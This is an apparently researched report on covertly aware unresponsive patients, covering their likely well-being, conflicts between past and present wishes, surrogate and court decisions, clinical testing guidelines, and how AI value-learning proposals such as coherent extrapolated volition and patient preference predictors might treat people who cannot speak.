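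Surveys of the general public have found similar views, with more uncertainty. Graham cites one in which 64 per cent would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state. For the minimally conscious state, 41 per cent would prefer to be allowed to die and 36 per cent were unsure. Answers also vary with religion and place. In the locked-in survey, the odds of wanting to be kept alive were about 1.7 times as high for religious respondents as for others. *Perspectives of healthcare providers on withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment and advanced directives* reports that fewer than a third of health professionals in the Chinese province of Zhejiang supported withdrawing treatment from vegetative patients.

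### Why outsiders expect more misery than patients report

Fifty-six per cent of outsiders would not want to be kept alive with locked-in syndrome, while 7 per cent of locked-in people wanted euthanasia. Comparing these figures exaggerates the disagreement, because a person can decline life support without wanting a doctor to end her life. Among the French patients, 58 per cent would refuse resuscitation, which is close to the outsiders' figure. But this comparison is also flawed, because people who are enjoying life may still refuse resuscitation, which is often brutal and may leave them worse off. The Polish patients' question about their ventilators was closest to the one the outsiders answered, and these patients were overwhelmingly in favour of staying alive.

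There is stronger evidence that other people underestimate how happy locked-in patients are. In their review *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) found that patients' quality of life was better than caregivers and relatives assumed. Even the Polish caregivers, nearly all of them close family members who lived with the patient, overestimated how depressed the patient was.

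One explanation is that patients overstate their well-being. They may be putting on a brave face, or a score of seven out of ten may mean something different to a person who can only move her eyes. Graham reviews research on such shifts in how people use the scale and concludes that they can't explain most of the gap.

Healthy people are also bad at imagining life with a disability. In one common error, which psychologists call the focusing illusion, someone asked to imagine paralysis thinks about not being able to walk and forgets that a paralysed person still listens to music, worries about her children and laughs at her brother's jokes. People also underestimate how much they would adapt. A person with a severe illness may come to care less about her career and more about her family, a change researchers call response shift.

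Some philosophers distrust this kind of adaptation. A woman who says she is content in an abusive marriage may have lowered her hopes to fit what she can get, and few people would conclude that she is doing well. Graham replies that people also revise their hopes sensibly. Someone who will never be good enough to play professional golf may decide to teach it, and be glad on reflection that he changed his mind. On this view, an adapted preference counts if the person would endorse it on reflection.

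That is a reasonable test, but a patient who can answer only yes or no can hardly take it. In a commentary on testing capacity, *Stable value sets, psychological well-being, and the disability paradox* (2013), Johnson points out that healthy people's low opinion of disabled life may also shape their advance directives. A healthy person's refusal of life support may therefore rest partly on a wrong prediction of how she would feel if disabled.

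### Where the comparison with locked-in people fails

Responding to the French survey, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that some patients presumed vegetative had turned out to be in a situation much like that of the locked-in respondents, and concluded that it would be unwise to make assumptions about such patients' state of mind. This is a fair warning against assuming misery, but the survey gives little reason to assume happiness either.

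A locked-in person's mind is usually intact, but a covertly aware patient often has widespread brain damage, which may affect her memory, mood and understanding as well as her movement. The damage could make her life worse, for instance by leaving her confused and frightened every time she wakes. It could also make her life easier, because a person who cannot picture the future may not grieve for it. Graham suggests that cognitive limitations may reduce the complexity of these patients' suffering.

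The French respondents could also do much more than their diagnosis suggests. Just over half had recovered some speech and 70 per cent some movement in their limbs. Recovering speech was one of the three factors independently linked to happiness. The others were a longer time since the injury and not having anxiety.

The biggest difference may be how other people treat the patient. According to Graham, the best predictor of a good life with locked-in syndrome is feeling supported by others. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues add that adapting takes time and help, and in their study the people who had been ill longest sought the most information. A patient whom everyone believes to be unconscious gets almost no such support or information. Nobody explains the accident to her or asks what she would like to hear on the radio, and visitors may talk over her bed as if she were not there. She might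 adapt if people treated her as present. The surveys of locked-in people provide little evidence about how patients fare while their awareness is undetected.

### Whether awareness is a reason to keep someone alive

Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, philosophers at Oxford, questioned the common assumption that a patient found to be aware should be kept alive. In *Brain Damage and the Moral Significance of Consciousness* (2009), they argued that awareness could strengthen the case for letting her die. The kind of consciousness that matters here, in their view, is experience itself, the fact that being this patient feels like something. Only a patient who has experiences can suffer from being kept alive, and she may suffer more if she retains enough of her mind to understand her situation.

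Wilkinson, Kahane and colleagues (2009), in *Functional neuroimaging and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment from vegetative patients*, give reasons for and against continuing treatment when a patient is aware. She may enjoy her family's company, may have a better chance of recovery, and might one day be able to say what she wants. But she may also be in pain, and a 2008 scanning study suggested that minimally conscious patients feel pain. If she is fully aware and nobody knows, her life could be compared with the worst form of solitary confinement.

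Dominic Wilkinson and Savulescu returned to the question in a 2013 commentary, *Is it better to be minimally conscious than vegetative?*, after an English court had refused to allow doctors to stop feeding a minimally conscious woman. Wilkinson and colleagues had already argued in 2009 that being minimally conscious might be considerably worse in one way, because of the pain. That argument depends on the bad experiences outweighing the good ones. If a vegetative patient's life contains no experience, it is neither good nor bad for her, and awareness can make it better or worse.

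Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no patient who met the criteria for a permanent vegetative state had shown signs of consciousness on a scan, but Patient 23 later did. They also wrote that no patient identified as conscious by a scan had gone on to live independently, but some intensive care patients have since regained functional independence within a year of a positive test. Their argument therefore fits a patient who has been stable for ten years much better than one in her second week.

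Graham's paper is the most direct reply to the claim that covertly aware patients are better off dead. Because death normally harms a person, he places the burden of proof on those who make this claim, and he argues that nobody has met that burden on any of the main theories of what makes a life go well.

If pleasure and the absence of pain are what matter, these patients may have both, as *Can they Feel?* argues. There is a little direct evidence. Fiacconi and Owen placed electrodes over the smiling and frowning muscles of two patients with a vegetative diagnosis and played them jokes mixed with ordinary sentences. In one patient, who had also followed commands using mental imagery, the jokes produced more activity in the smiling muscle and less in the frowning one, as they do in healthy people.

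If a good life means getting what one wants, how good the patient's life is depends on whether their wants have changed. If it means having objective goods, such as knowledge and close relationships, the patient has lost much but keeps some of them. Graham thinks that being cared for is a real relationship even for someone who can't respond. The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins (not the palliative care specialist) offers a simpler threshold, summarised in *The ethical relevance of the unconscious*. She argues that life can be good for someone who is able to care about something, which takes only the ability to recognise it over time and to have feelings about it. The other possible threshold she considers is the ability to relate to other people.

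Graham argues persuasively that nobody knows whether these lives are worse than death. His argument about the burden of proof is weaker, because feeding and ventilating a patient for decades can also harm her, and doctors would normally need her consent. He says that death is presumed harmful especially when the person has expressed no wish to die, so the presumption weakens for a patient who refused life support in advance.

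The comparison with solitary confinement fits a patient better before anyone has discovered her awareness than afterwards. Once staff know, they can talk to her, treat her pain and put hockey on the television. Graham accepts that many patients languish in care homes without any of this, and that their lives may not be worth living. It would make sense to improve such a patient's care for a few months and look for any sign that it has helped before concluding that she would be better off dead.

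### Whose wish counts when the two conflict

The best-known argument about earlier and later wishes concerns dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin imagines that years earlier, Margo signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she became demented, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

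Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern things that feel good while they last, such as a warm bath. Critical interests concern what makes a life good by the person's own standards, such as raising her children well or not ending her days dependent on strangers. In his view, people have a right to make their own decisions because this lets them shape their lives according to their character. Margo can no longer do this, so he thinks her earlier decision still holds, even though she enjoys her life now, and that treating her would override her autonomy. Dworkin concedes that people might still find it unforgivable to let someone so happy die.

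Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who sign such documents often know little about the condition and can't correct their mistakes once they have it. She also argued that many people do not think of their lives as a story that needs a fitting end, and that Margo is alive now, with pleasures the antibiotics would let her keep. Dresser would put the present patient's interests ahead of the earlier instruction.

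A drawback of this approach is that if a person writes a directive because she fears a contented but diminished old age, Dresser would set it aside in exactly that situation. The directive would still have force if she were unconscious or suffering.

Dresser also raised the more radical possibility that severe brain damage might leave a different person in the same body. In that case, the document would have no more authority than one written by a stranger. This hardly fits the covertly aware patients who have communicated. Patient 23 still knew his father's name, and the man who liked hockey said he still enjoyed it.

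Agnieszka Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) takes a position between the two. She accepts Dworkin's emphasis on values but argues that a person can have them without being able to consider her life as a whole. Someone with dementia who cares about being useful, and thinks it would be a loss to stop caring, is entitled to have that value respected now, even if others have to work out how to act on it.

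*Death as the extinction of the source of value* comes closer to Dworkin's view. It describes Daniel, who can still feel but has lost his more complex mental abilities, and who once asked for life support to stop in such a condition. It argues that Daniel is the same valuing subject as before, only damaged, so stopping treatment carries out his own decision about himself. But then his present feelings are also his, and the argument needs a further reason to rank his earlier judgement above them. Daniel is also a poor match for a patient who can follow instructions in a scanner, because he has only sentience left.

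### A refusal, then a sign of contentment

The sixty-year-old woman from the beginning of this report can serve as a test case. After watching her brother die on a ventilator, she told her daughter that she would refuse life support. Suppose that a year after the crash she is still on a ventilator. On several days, she correctly answers questions with known answers by EEG. She then answers yes to "Do you enjoy your daughter's visits?" and "Are you comfortable?", and no to "Are you sad most days?" Nobody has been able to establish whether she understands what the ventilator does.

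By Kahane and Savulescu's reasoning, the patient's awareness counts in favour of treatment as long as her experiences are good on the whole. They might change their minds if nurses found that turning her always caused her pain. Graham would say that nobody has shown her life to be worse than death, though he would have to give her earlier refusal of treatment some weight.

Dworkin's answer depends on why she refused. If she dreaded the suffering she had seen in her brother, her contentment means that what she feared has not happened, and there may be no conflict. If she could not bear the idea of a machine keeping her alive, whatever her mood, the conflict is real and her earlier decision stands. Her daughter might know which reason she had, but the mother may never have separated the two.

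Covert awareness also makes Dworkin's argument hard to apply, because the argument concerns people who have lost the ability to direct their lives, and doctors cannot yet tell whether this woman has. If she has kept that ability, she can overrule her earlier self, and by Dworkin's own principles doctors should try to find out what she now thinks. Dresser's approach is easier to use here because it requires only an estimate of how she is faring. Jaworska's would give extra weight to the visits if they matter to her as well as please her.

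Continuing this woman's ventilator for now seems to be the better choice. When she refused it, she was imagining a different kind of life from the one she has now, which she appears to enjoy. Her doctors could still act on her refusal later, but they could not reverse her death. The case would be much harder if she had written that she wanted no life support "even if I seem happy", because she would then have foreseen the evidence that others are using to set her refusal aside.

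Her doctors could keep the ventilator on and still agree not to restart her heart if it stops. Half of the happy people in the French survey did not want resuscitation, so her contentment is poor evidence that she would want it. What she told her daughter is some evidence that she would not.

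## Who decides now: families, advance directives, courts and guidelines

Someone usually has to decide about an unresponsive patient's treatment long before anyone can ask the patient about her life. Tabitha Williams had to do this in October 2024, after her husband Aaron, a 30-year-old with type 1 diabetes, had a cardiac arrest that starved his brain of oxygen. Katie Engelhart told their story in *The New York Times Magazine* in April 2026, and the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 retells it in *Soțul tău e acum o legumă* ("Your husband is now a vegetable"). On the eleventh day, with Aaron in a coma and on a ventilator, a palliative care doctor asked Tabitha to decide how far treatment should go. The doctor told her to go by what Aaron would have wanted, or, if she didn't know, by what she believed he would have wanted. If she had no idea, she should go by what she thought was best for him.

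Doctors and lawyers in many countries use a similar order, but start with the patient's advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would accept or refuse. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* explains that surrogates should follow the directive if there is one, and otherwise use substituted judgement, choosing what they believe she would have chosen. If they can't tell, they should act in her best interests, which here means what a reasonable person would want in her place, such as less suffering.

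Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, relatives can decide for a patient only if she or a court has formally given them that power. Doctors must act in her best interests. To determine these, they must consider her past and present wishes and consult the people close to her, so her probable choice is part of the best-interests decision. A valid refusal that she made in advance takes precedence over that decision.

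### Instructions written before the injury

Mackenzie Graham estimates in *Precedent Autonomy* that only 25 to 30 per cent of people have an advance directive. Older people are more likely to have one, while patients who regain covert awareness tend to be young or middle-aged.

Most directives are also too general to help. A statement such as "I would not want to receive life-sustaining treatment" gives a relative little guidance about a patient who might be aware, because few people have thought about being aware and unable to show it. Suppose a man signs a form refusing tube feeding if he is ever permanently unconscious, and a crash later leaves him apparently vegetative. If an EEG shows that he follows commands, his directive does not cover his case, although he might have dreaded being trapped in his body more than being unconscious. If nobody tests him, his doctors may follow the directive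 and let him die while he is aware.

A better form would solve only part of this problem. Before an operation, doctors make sure that a patient understands what she is agreeing to. Graham argues that to make an equally informed choice about covert awareness, she would need to know that she would be unable to move and wholly dependent on others, but not necessarily in pain, and perhaps able to enjoy some things. She would also need to know how much depends on her care. Even researchers know little about what the condition is like.

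In England, an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment binds doctors only if it is in writing, signed and witnessed, and states that it applies even if life is at risk. What the sixty-year-old woman in the earlier example told her daughter would not qualify, though doctors and judges would have to consider it as evidence of her wishes.

Even when patients have expressed their wishes, the people treating them often don't learn of them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study at several hospitals in which the care orders in patients' records matched their stated preferences only 30.2 per cent of the time.

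### How often relatives guess right

In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices and found that the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes the 16 studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 hypothetical scenarios. In one scenario, patients imagined that a major stroke had left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. They chose which treatments they would accept, and their surrogates separately predicted their choices.

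The figure is less impressive than it looks. If 60 of every 100 patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who always guessed "refuse" would be right 60 times.

A newer synthesis of such studies, in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median agreement of 71 per cent, with half of the results between 64 and 75 per cent. In one of the studies, accuracy ranged from 17 to 97 per cent depending on the scenario. Another review, cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, found that surrogates were more accurate when the scenario was more extreme. A relative asked about covert awareness would have to predict a choice about a condition the patient had probably never heard of and whose outcome is uncertain, so 68 per cent may be optimistic.

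Evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's preferences beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. A 1994 study in the dementia synthesis found that surrogates who had done so were more accurate. The 68 per cent review found no significant improvement, and surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin appointed by law. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), such conversations seem only to make surrogates answer "I don't know" less often. Relatives may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

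Surrogates' own attitudes also make it harder to follow the patient's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not completely set aside their own. Some errors may come from a different tolerance for risk. A husband who would accept treatment with a small chance of recovery may choose it for a wife who would refuse it.

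All these studies compare the surrogate's prediction with what a person says while still able to speak, so they can't show whether that person would say the same after an injury. Graham thinks this matters most for covertly aware patients, who may have formed new values that nobody knows about. He imagines Frieda, a 32-year-old who has appeared vegetative since a cycling accident two months earlier. Her husband believes she would refuse to live with severe disability, because of how she spoke about her grandmother's last years. Her parents and sister think she could come to find such a life acceptable.

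The usual order favours the husband. Graham would instead have the family ask how Frieda is likely to experience the life ahead of her. They could consider whether she tends towards optimism, how she has coped with setbacks, how good her care would be and how well they could manage. These are better questions to ask about a patient who may be aware, but they make it easier for relatives to read their own hopes into the answers.

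### Withdrawal in the first days

McDonough reports that 70 per cent of intensive care deaths from traumatic brain injury follow the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, often within three days. Sadler, in *Tens of Thousands of Patients in 'Vegetative State'*, an article for the campaign group Oregon Right to Life, attributes the figure to Canadian hospitals. It appears to come from a 2011 study of six trauma centres by Alexis Turgeon and colleagues. About 32 per cent of patients in the study died, so roughly 22 of every 100 admitted died after doctors withdrew treatment. The share of deaths that followed withdrawal ranged from about 45 to 87 per cent across the hospitals, which suggests that the outcome depended partly on which hospital treated the patient.

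Very few of these patients could have had a test for covert awareness first. In the six-centre study, only 90 of the 353 patients had the test within 28 days of their injury, and most hospitals don't offer one. Nobody knows how many of the patients who die in the first three days could have followed a command. In Jan Claassen's intensive care study, about one in seven did so within days, but the rate may be lower among patients whose treatment is withdrawn, since those patients tend to have the worst injuries.

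Doctors ask families early about withdrawing treatment because of what intensive care specialists call a "window of opportunity", the period when a patient still depends on a ventilator and will usually die quickly if it is turned off. Once the patient can breathe unaided, letting them die means stopping food and water, and death takes much longer. Families find this far harder to bear, so many patients whose families agree to a feeding tube go on living in whatever condition they reach.

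No one explicitly told Tabitha about the window. She thought letting Aaron die while there was any hope would be murder, so she asked for the feeding tube.

### What a label does to later care

Towards the end of the month, Aaron opened his eyes. Tabitha thought his gaze stopped on her face. He scored very low on a bedside examination, and doctors diagnosed a persistent vegetative state. They told her he could not think, see or feel pain, and that if he seemed to squeeze her hand it was only a reflex. They advised her to start looking for a care home.

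She soon found news reports of the six-centre study, published less than two months before Aaron collapsed, and wondered why nobody had mentioned that he might be able to hear her. The "one in four" figure in those reports was too high for him, because few patients pass such a test after a cardiac arrest. But even visibly responsive patients usually fail it, so his doctors had no basis for being certain that he was unaware. The gaze that Tabitha noticed could have been a sign of awareness that a single examination missed.

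The diagnosis can then affect care in ways that make it harder to correct. *20 years after we knew* (2026), a Religion News Service opinion column about Engelhart's article, says that once "vegetative" is on a patient's chart, rehabilitation and reassessment stop, insurers stop authorising care, and doctors turn away from a relative's video of a possible response. The columnist is campaigning against the label, and "stop" is probably too strong for many hospitals. But McDonough also reports that unresponsive patients seldom meet the admission criteria for rehabilitation units and usually end up in long-term care with little access to treatment. Patients who get no skilled examination there have little chance of showing that the label is wrong.

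### Awareness and past wishes in the English courts

In 1993, in the case of Tony Bland, the House of Lords held that treatment gives no benefit to a patient in a permanent vegetative state, so judges had nothing to weigh against stopping it. That reasoning did not apply to patients with some awareness, and awareness was decisive in the first English case about such a patient, *W v M & Ors* (Court of Protection, 2011).

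M was 43 when a brain infection left her severely disabled in 2003. Her family applied to court in 2007 to have her tube feeding stopped, supported by doctors who believed she was vegetative. During the proceedings, an occupational therapist spent three weeks assessing her and found that she could press a buzzer on request. An expert who had previously seen no clinical reason to continue treatment then accepted that she was minimally conscious.

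The family went ahead with the case. M's sister and partner described remarks she had made about the Bland case and when older relatives went into nursing homes. They took these to mean that she would not want to live in her present condition. Mr Justice Baker believed them but gave the remarks little weight. M had not been talking about the minimally conscious state, and he could not treat them as a clear indication of what she would want now, eight years into her illness.

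He then compared the advantages of stopping and continuing M's feeding. She was regularly, though not constantly, in pain, and would very probably never recover full consciousness. But her carers persuaded him that she enjoyed company and music, and that outings might give her more pleasure. He refused to let the feeding stop, calling the preservation of life the decisive factor, and he left in place an instruction not to restart her heart.

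His reasoning drew severe criticism in the *British Medical Journal* for giving too little weight to what M had said, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2017). Few people foresee the exact condition they will be in, so if only remarks about that condition count for much, almost nobody's will.

Five years later, another judge put the patient's wishes first. Paul Briggs, a police officer, suffered a severe brain injury in a traffic accident in 2015 and was minimally conscious. *Briggs v The Walton Centre NHS Trust & Another* (Court of Protection, 2016) records that two consultants wanted him to have six months of specialist rehabilitation. He might become more aware and perhaps able to make simple choices, but both agreed he would always depend on others for all his physical care. His wife argued that he would have refused further treatment.

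Mr Justice Charles accepted that Briggs's life had value and that the law strongly presumes in favour of continuing such a life. He also listed things Briggs might never have considered, including how a brain injury could change his feelings about severe disability. But he was sure what Briggs would have wanted, called this "the weightiest and so determinative factor", and allowed the feeding to stop.

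Charles had a more recent Supreme Court ruling to guide him than Baker did, the 2013 case *Aintree v James*, which told judges to consider the patient's point of view. But the main difference is that Charles asked what Briggs himself would have decided. According to the law firm Ward Hadaway, he was sure that Briggs would have refused the feeding if he had sat in the judge's chair and heard all the evidence. That is close to extrapolated volition, because the imagined Briggs knows everything about his prognosis, but he still has the values he held before the injury. The hospital trust's lawyer argued that the injured man might become content, and the judge's question makes little allowance for values that change through living with the injury. Nobody can check, but a judge who hears several relatives over four days may well predict a patient's choice more accurately than surrogates do in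 surveys, where they are right 68 per cent of the time.

Baker had ruled that every decision to stop tube feeding a vegetative or minimally conscious patient must go to court. In *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018), the Supreme Court held that no judge need approve such a decision if everyone agrees and the doctors follow the Act and professional guidance. Mr Y had a cardiac arrest in 2017 that left him with a prolonged disorder of consciousness, and his family and doctors agreed that his feeding should stop. Cases should still go to court when people disagree or the decision is finely balanced.

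Staying out of court when nobody disputes the decision spares families a long and painful case, but it removes a check that helped M, who pressed the buzzer in an assessment prompted by the court proceedings. If a family and its doctors all wrongly believe that the patient is unconscious, no judge will ask for another examination. The remaining check is the second opinion that professional guidance calls for, which helps only if the second doctor examines the patient thoroughly.

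Disagreements do go to court. New Law Journal's *Court of Appeal rules on clinical decisions & mental capacity* (2026) reports on a man who never regained consciousness after a stroke, although his family believed he was responding. He died on the morning of the hearing. According to Medical Futility Blog's *UK Hospitals Cannot Unilaterally Withdraw Life-sustaining Treatment* (2026), the court ruled that doctors can't avoid the best-interests test by calling withdrawing treatment a purely clinical decision.

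Past wishes can also keep a patient alive. YD, a 60-year-old man, was vegetative after a brain haemorrhage in October 2024. Kitzinger, who observed the hearing, reports in *Commentary on Re YD (Refusal of Withdrawal of Treatment)* (2025) that his consultant and an independent expert both said that continuing to feed him was not in his best interests. His family and friends disagreed, and by the end so did the official who represented him. *Patient in permanent vegetative state to be kept alive* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) reports that YD had believed strongly in spiritual healing, and that the judge refused to let the feeding stop. *There are more things in heaven and earth that are dreamt of* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2025) calls such an outcome the flipside of the intense focus on a patient's values.

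Under the reasoning in Bland's case, YD's lack of awareness would have decided the case. The court in M's case gave her awareness more weight than her past remarks, but in Briggs's case the court put his past wishes first. Judges now seem to care more about what patients valued than about how conscious they are. On that approach, a positive brain scan would not decide a case by itself, but it could affect one, because an aware patient may suffer or enjoy her life and might be able to express a wish. The courts in all these cases had to judge the patient's condition from behaviour, so it is unclear how much weight a judge would give to evidence that a patient follows commands only in a scanner.

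In India, Harish Rana was an engineering student when a fall in 2013 left him in a vegetative state. The Telegraph India's *Case confronts end-of-life care grey area in landmark Supreme Court decision* reports that the Delhi High Court and the Supreme Court both turned his parents down in 2024. Doctors blamed this on a confusion between stopping artificial feeding and actively killing a patient. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that artificial feeding is medical treatment, and that continuing it was no longer in Rana's best interests.

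The court asked for a palliative care plan, which specialists expected to include morphine and the sedative midazolam. It makes sense to give these drugs to any patient in his position, because they could prevent a great deal of suffering if the diagnosis is wrong and would make no difference to a patient who feels nothing.

### What guidelines advise about brain tests

The main American, European and British guidelines disagree about whether doctors should look for covert command following at all.

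Giacino, Katz and colleagues (2018) wrote the American guideline, *Practice guideline update*, for the American Academy of Neurology and two other bodies. They advise that clinicians "may" use functional imaging or EEG when repeated bedside examinations leave doubt about a patient's awareness, or when something such as paralysis could be hiding it. (Graham's paper gives this as "should", but the guideline uses "may", the weakest of its three grades.) If a test suggests awareness, clinicians may examine the patient more often and may postpone any cut in rehabilitation. The guideline's strongest grade applies to what families are told in the first 28 days, when clinicians must not say that such patients always do badly.

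The European Academy of Neurology's 2020 guideline suggests considering an fMRI command test for any patient who follows no command at the bedside. This is a weak recommendation based on moderate evidence. The guideline advises using fMRI tests that involve no task only in research. It also advises classifying each patient by the highest level of consciousness shown by bedside examination, EEG or imaging.

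That rule protects patients whose awareness one method misses, but it also adds up the methods' false positives. If each of the three methods wrongly indicated awareness in 5 per cent of unaware patients, and their errors were unrelated, about 14 per cent of those patients would be diagnosed with a higher level of consciousness than they have.

The British guideline, which the Royal College of Physicians issued in 2020, is the most cautious about fMRI and EEG command tests. It relies on structured observation of behaviour over time and leaves these tests to research programmes. So a patient who does not respond at the bedside might qualify for a scan under the European advice but get one in Britain only by joining a study.

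None of the three guidelines appears to have been fully revised in 2025 or 2026. The European advice is the most sensible for a hospital that can test well, and the British caution makes sense for one that doesn't know how often its own procedure gives false positives. Aubinet and colleagues have proposed minimum reporting standards for these tests, which would make it easier to tell the two kinds of hospital apart.

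### Whether to test, and what to tell the family

The most common worry about telling families is false hope. A wife who hears that her husband followed a command may expect him to come home, although a positive result years after an injury does little to predict recovery. But Tabitha found the six-centre study by herself within weeks. Saying nothing to someone like her does not prevent false hope, because she is left to apply the study's figure of one in four to a man whose type of injury makes it misleading. She is also left to wonder what else the doctors have kept from her.

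A negative result can do more damage. Relatives may take it as proof that the patient is not aware, and a doctor who already favours withdrawing treatment may treat it as confirmation. Explaining the test's limits beforehand is better than not testing. The doctor can tell the family that a positive result could change the plan and that a negative one, on its own, will not. If the patient had a cardiac arrest, the doctor could add that the test misses most patients who are plainly conscious. If the family still can't accept that awareness may be present but undetected, it may be kinder to delay the test.

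Waiting for a test can also mean that a family loses the chance to let a patient die quickly. Suppose a daughter is fairly sure that her mother would refuse a life of dependence, but delays for two weeks to get a test. By then her mother may be breathing unaided, and allowing her to die would mean withdrawing food and water. This is the most serious argument against testing early. A court or the doctors could approve the withdrawal later, but that doesn't fully answer the argument, because families find that step much harder to take. Graham notes that families who take part in covert awareness research have rarely gone on to withdraw treatment. The daughter and the doctors could agree in advance on a date to reconsider, and on what they would do if nothing had changed. If the evidence that her mother would refuse is very strong, the daughter may reasonably decide that no test result would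 change that.

Bhardwaj, Edlow and Young (2026) studied what clinicians and families think about using these results in decisions. In *From fMRI to Family Meeting*, they point out that growing recognition of covert consciousness makes surrogates' uncertainty especially prominent. A surrogate who learns that her mother may be aware has more to be unsure about, and she may also feel guilty about what visitors said over the bed or about having considered withdrawing life support. This is a reason to have someone available to explain the result and answer questions afterwards, but a poor reason to withhold information that could change how staff treat her mother's pain.

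Cost and access are more practical objections. Scanners and people who can interpret these tests are scarce. Aaron Williams had been without insulin partly because his family had not found a primary care doctor who accepted Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. A test available only to families who know about it and can travel would widen such gaps in access to care. Access to lawyers is also uneven. M's family relied on lawyers working for free. Briggs's wife had public funding, and the judge thought she could hardly have put her case without it.

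Refusing the test to everyone would treat patients equally, but none would benefit. McDonough describes a cheaper arrangement planned at Massachusetts General Hospital, in which community hospitals would record the data and specialists in Boston would interpret them. Massachusetts General already offers remote second opinions. Bedside EEG would suit this arrangement better than fMRI.

A hospital with little money should probably start with repeated bedside examinations. In Liège, these revealed awareness in about a third of the patients who had looked vegetative, while the six-centre brain tests found it in a fifth of those thought unconscious. The comparison is rough because the groups differ. Five more sessions need only a trained examiner and a few hours, and they produce signs that relatives can see, which may be easier to accept than a statistical result from a computer.

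Both the patient and her family need to know the result. A patient who can follow a command can probably understand at least part of an explanation, so staff should tell her that they know she is aware, what happened to her and what they plan to do next. They can also explain what happened and what comes next to patients who have not been tested.

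## Whether a machine with better sensing should treat unresponsive people as having current wishes

Doctors, relatives and judges can argue about an unresponsive patient's wishes case by case, but people who design an AI system to act on what people want must decide in advance whose wishes count and what counts as evidence of a wish. Such systems usually learn what people want from what they say, choose or click on. An unresponsive patient does none of these things, so unless someone designs for such patients, the system will in effect treat them as wanting nothing.

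Better sensors would give the machine some data about an unresponsive patient, such as tiny facial movements or changes in brain activity. Its designers would still have to decide what it should do when the signal is faint and when there is none.

### Coherent extrapolated volition and people who cannot speak

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, made the best-known attempt at a general rule in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a future AI far more capable than people should be built to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and to act where those wishes agree.

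Yudkowsky explains volition with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky would say his volition is box B, so a friend who knows where the diamond is does not help him by handing over box A. To work out Fred's volition, the AI needs to know a good deal about him, and Yudkowsky suggests that this might include "a complete readout of your brain-state". One can infer from this that Fred would not have to speak, but Yudkowsky does not discuss people in comas or people who are aware and cannot show it.

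Yudkowsky comes closest to this question in a passage about infants, "brain-damage cases" and people with Alzheimer's disease. There he argues against a design in which the AI would give each individual their own extrapolated wish. The wishes of such people, extrapolated separately, might be too simple to include a wish for what everyone else would call rescue. A later civilisation might let them go their own way, or it might require every mind below some standard to grow until it reached it, much as a six-year-old has to grow up before making an adult's choices. Yudkowsky admits that abandoning infants to their present psychology looks to him like following philosophy off a cliff, but he leaves the choice to the extrapolated wishes of humanity as a whole.

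The passage concerns people whose wishes may really be simple. A covertly aware patient could be one of them, but could also have fairly ordinary wishes that nobody can see, a case the passage doesn't cover.

A later statement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is clearer about who is included. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone now alive, including people with no power to object, such as very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and any frozen "cryonics" patients whom doctors could one day revive. According to the page, ignoring these people would be unfair and might offend their relatives, and they too will live in the future that the AI shapes. The page excludes the dead, mostly because "people who are still alive" is a simple line that everyone can agree on.

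The page does not mention unresponsive patients. The same reasons for inclusion seem to apply to them without their first having to pass a test, since they are alive and powerless and have relatives who would certainly take offence if they were left out. But inclusion only gives a patient a share in the outcome. An unconscious patient has no current volition to extrapolate, and someone still has to find out what an aware patient wants.

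Yudkowsky warns against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because we are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. This safeguard fails for a silent patient, who cannot disagree and so cannot correct a relative, doctor or machine that has gone too far.

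Arbital describes this as a goal for an extremely advanced AI and advises against trying it with the first such AI. Researchers are working on two much cruder ways of learning what an unresponsive patient wants.

### Predicting a choice from past words and records

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and record traits such as their age, religion and education. A statistical model would estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar traits would choose. Critics replied that this relies on the wrong kind of evidence, because a woman's care would depend on what other women like her want.

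*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tries to meet that objection by using the patient's own words. The researchers would start with a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words come next, and train it further on her emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. The training data might also include her choices in a game, such as between a longer life and a more comfortable one. Developers could give the medical material more influence than her shopping history by repeating it more often in training. The predictor would estimate which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to reach the decision, and how sure she would be.

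Their example is S, a married woman of 26 who has been vegetative for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A survey-based predictor might indicate that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding, while one trained on her writing might indicate that she would want it.

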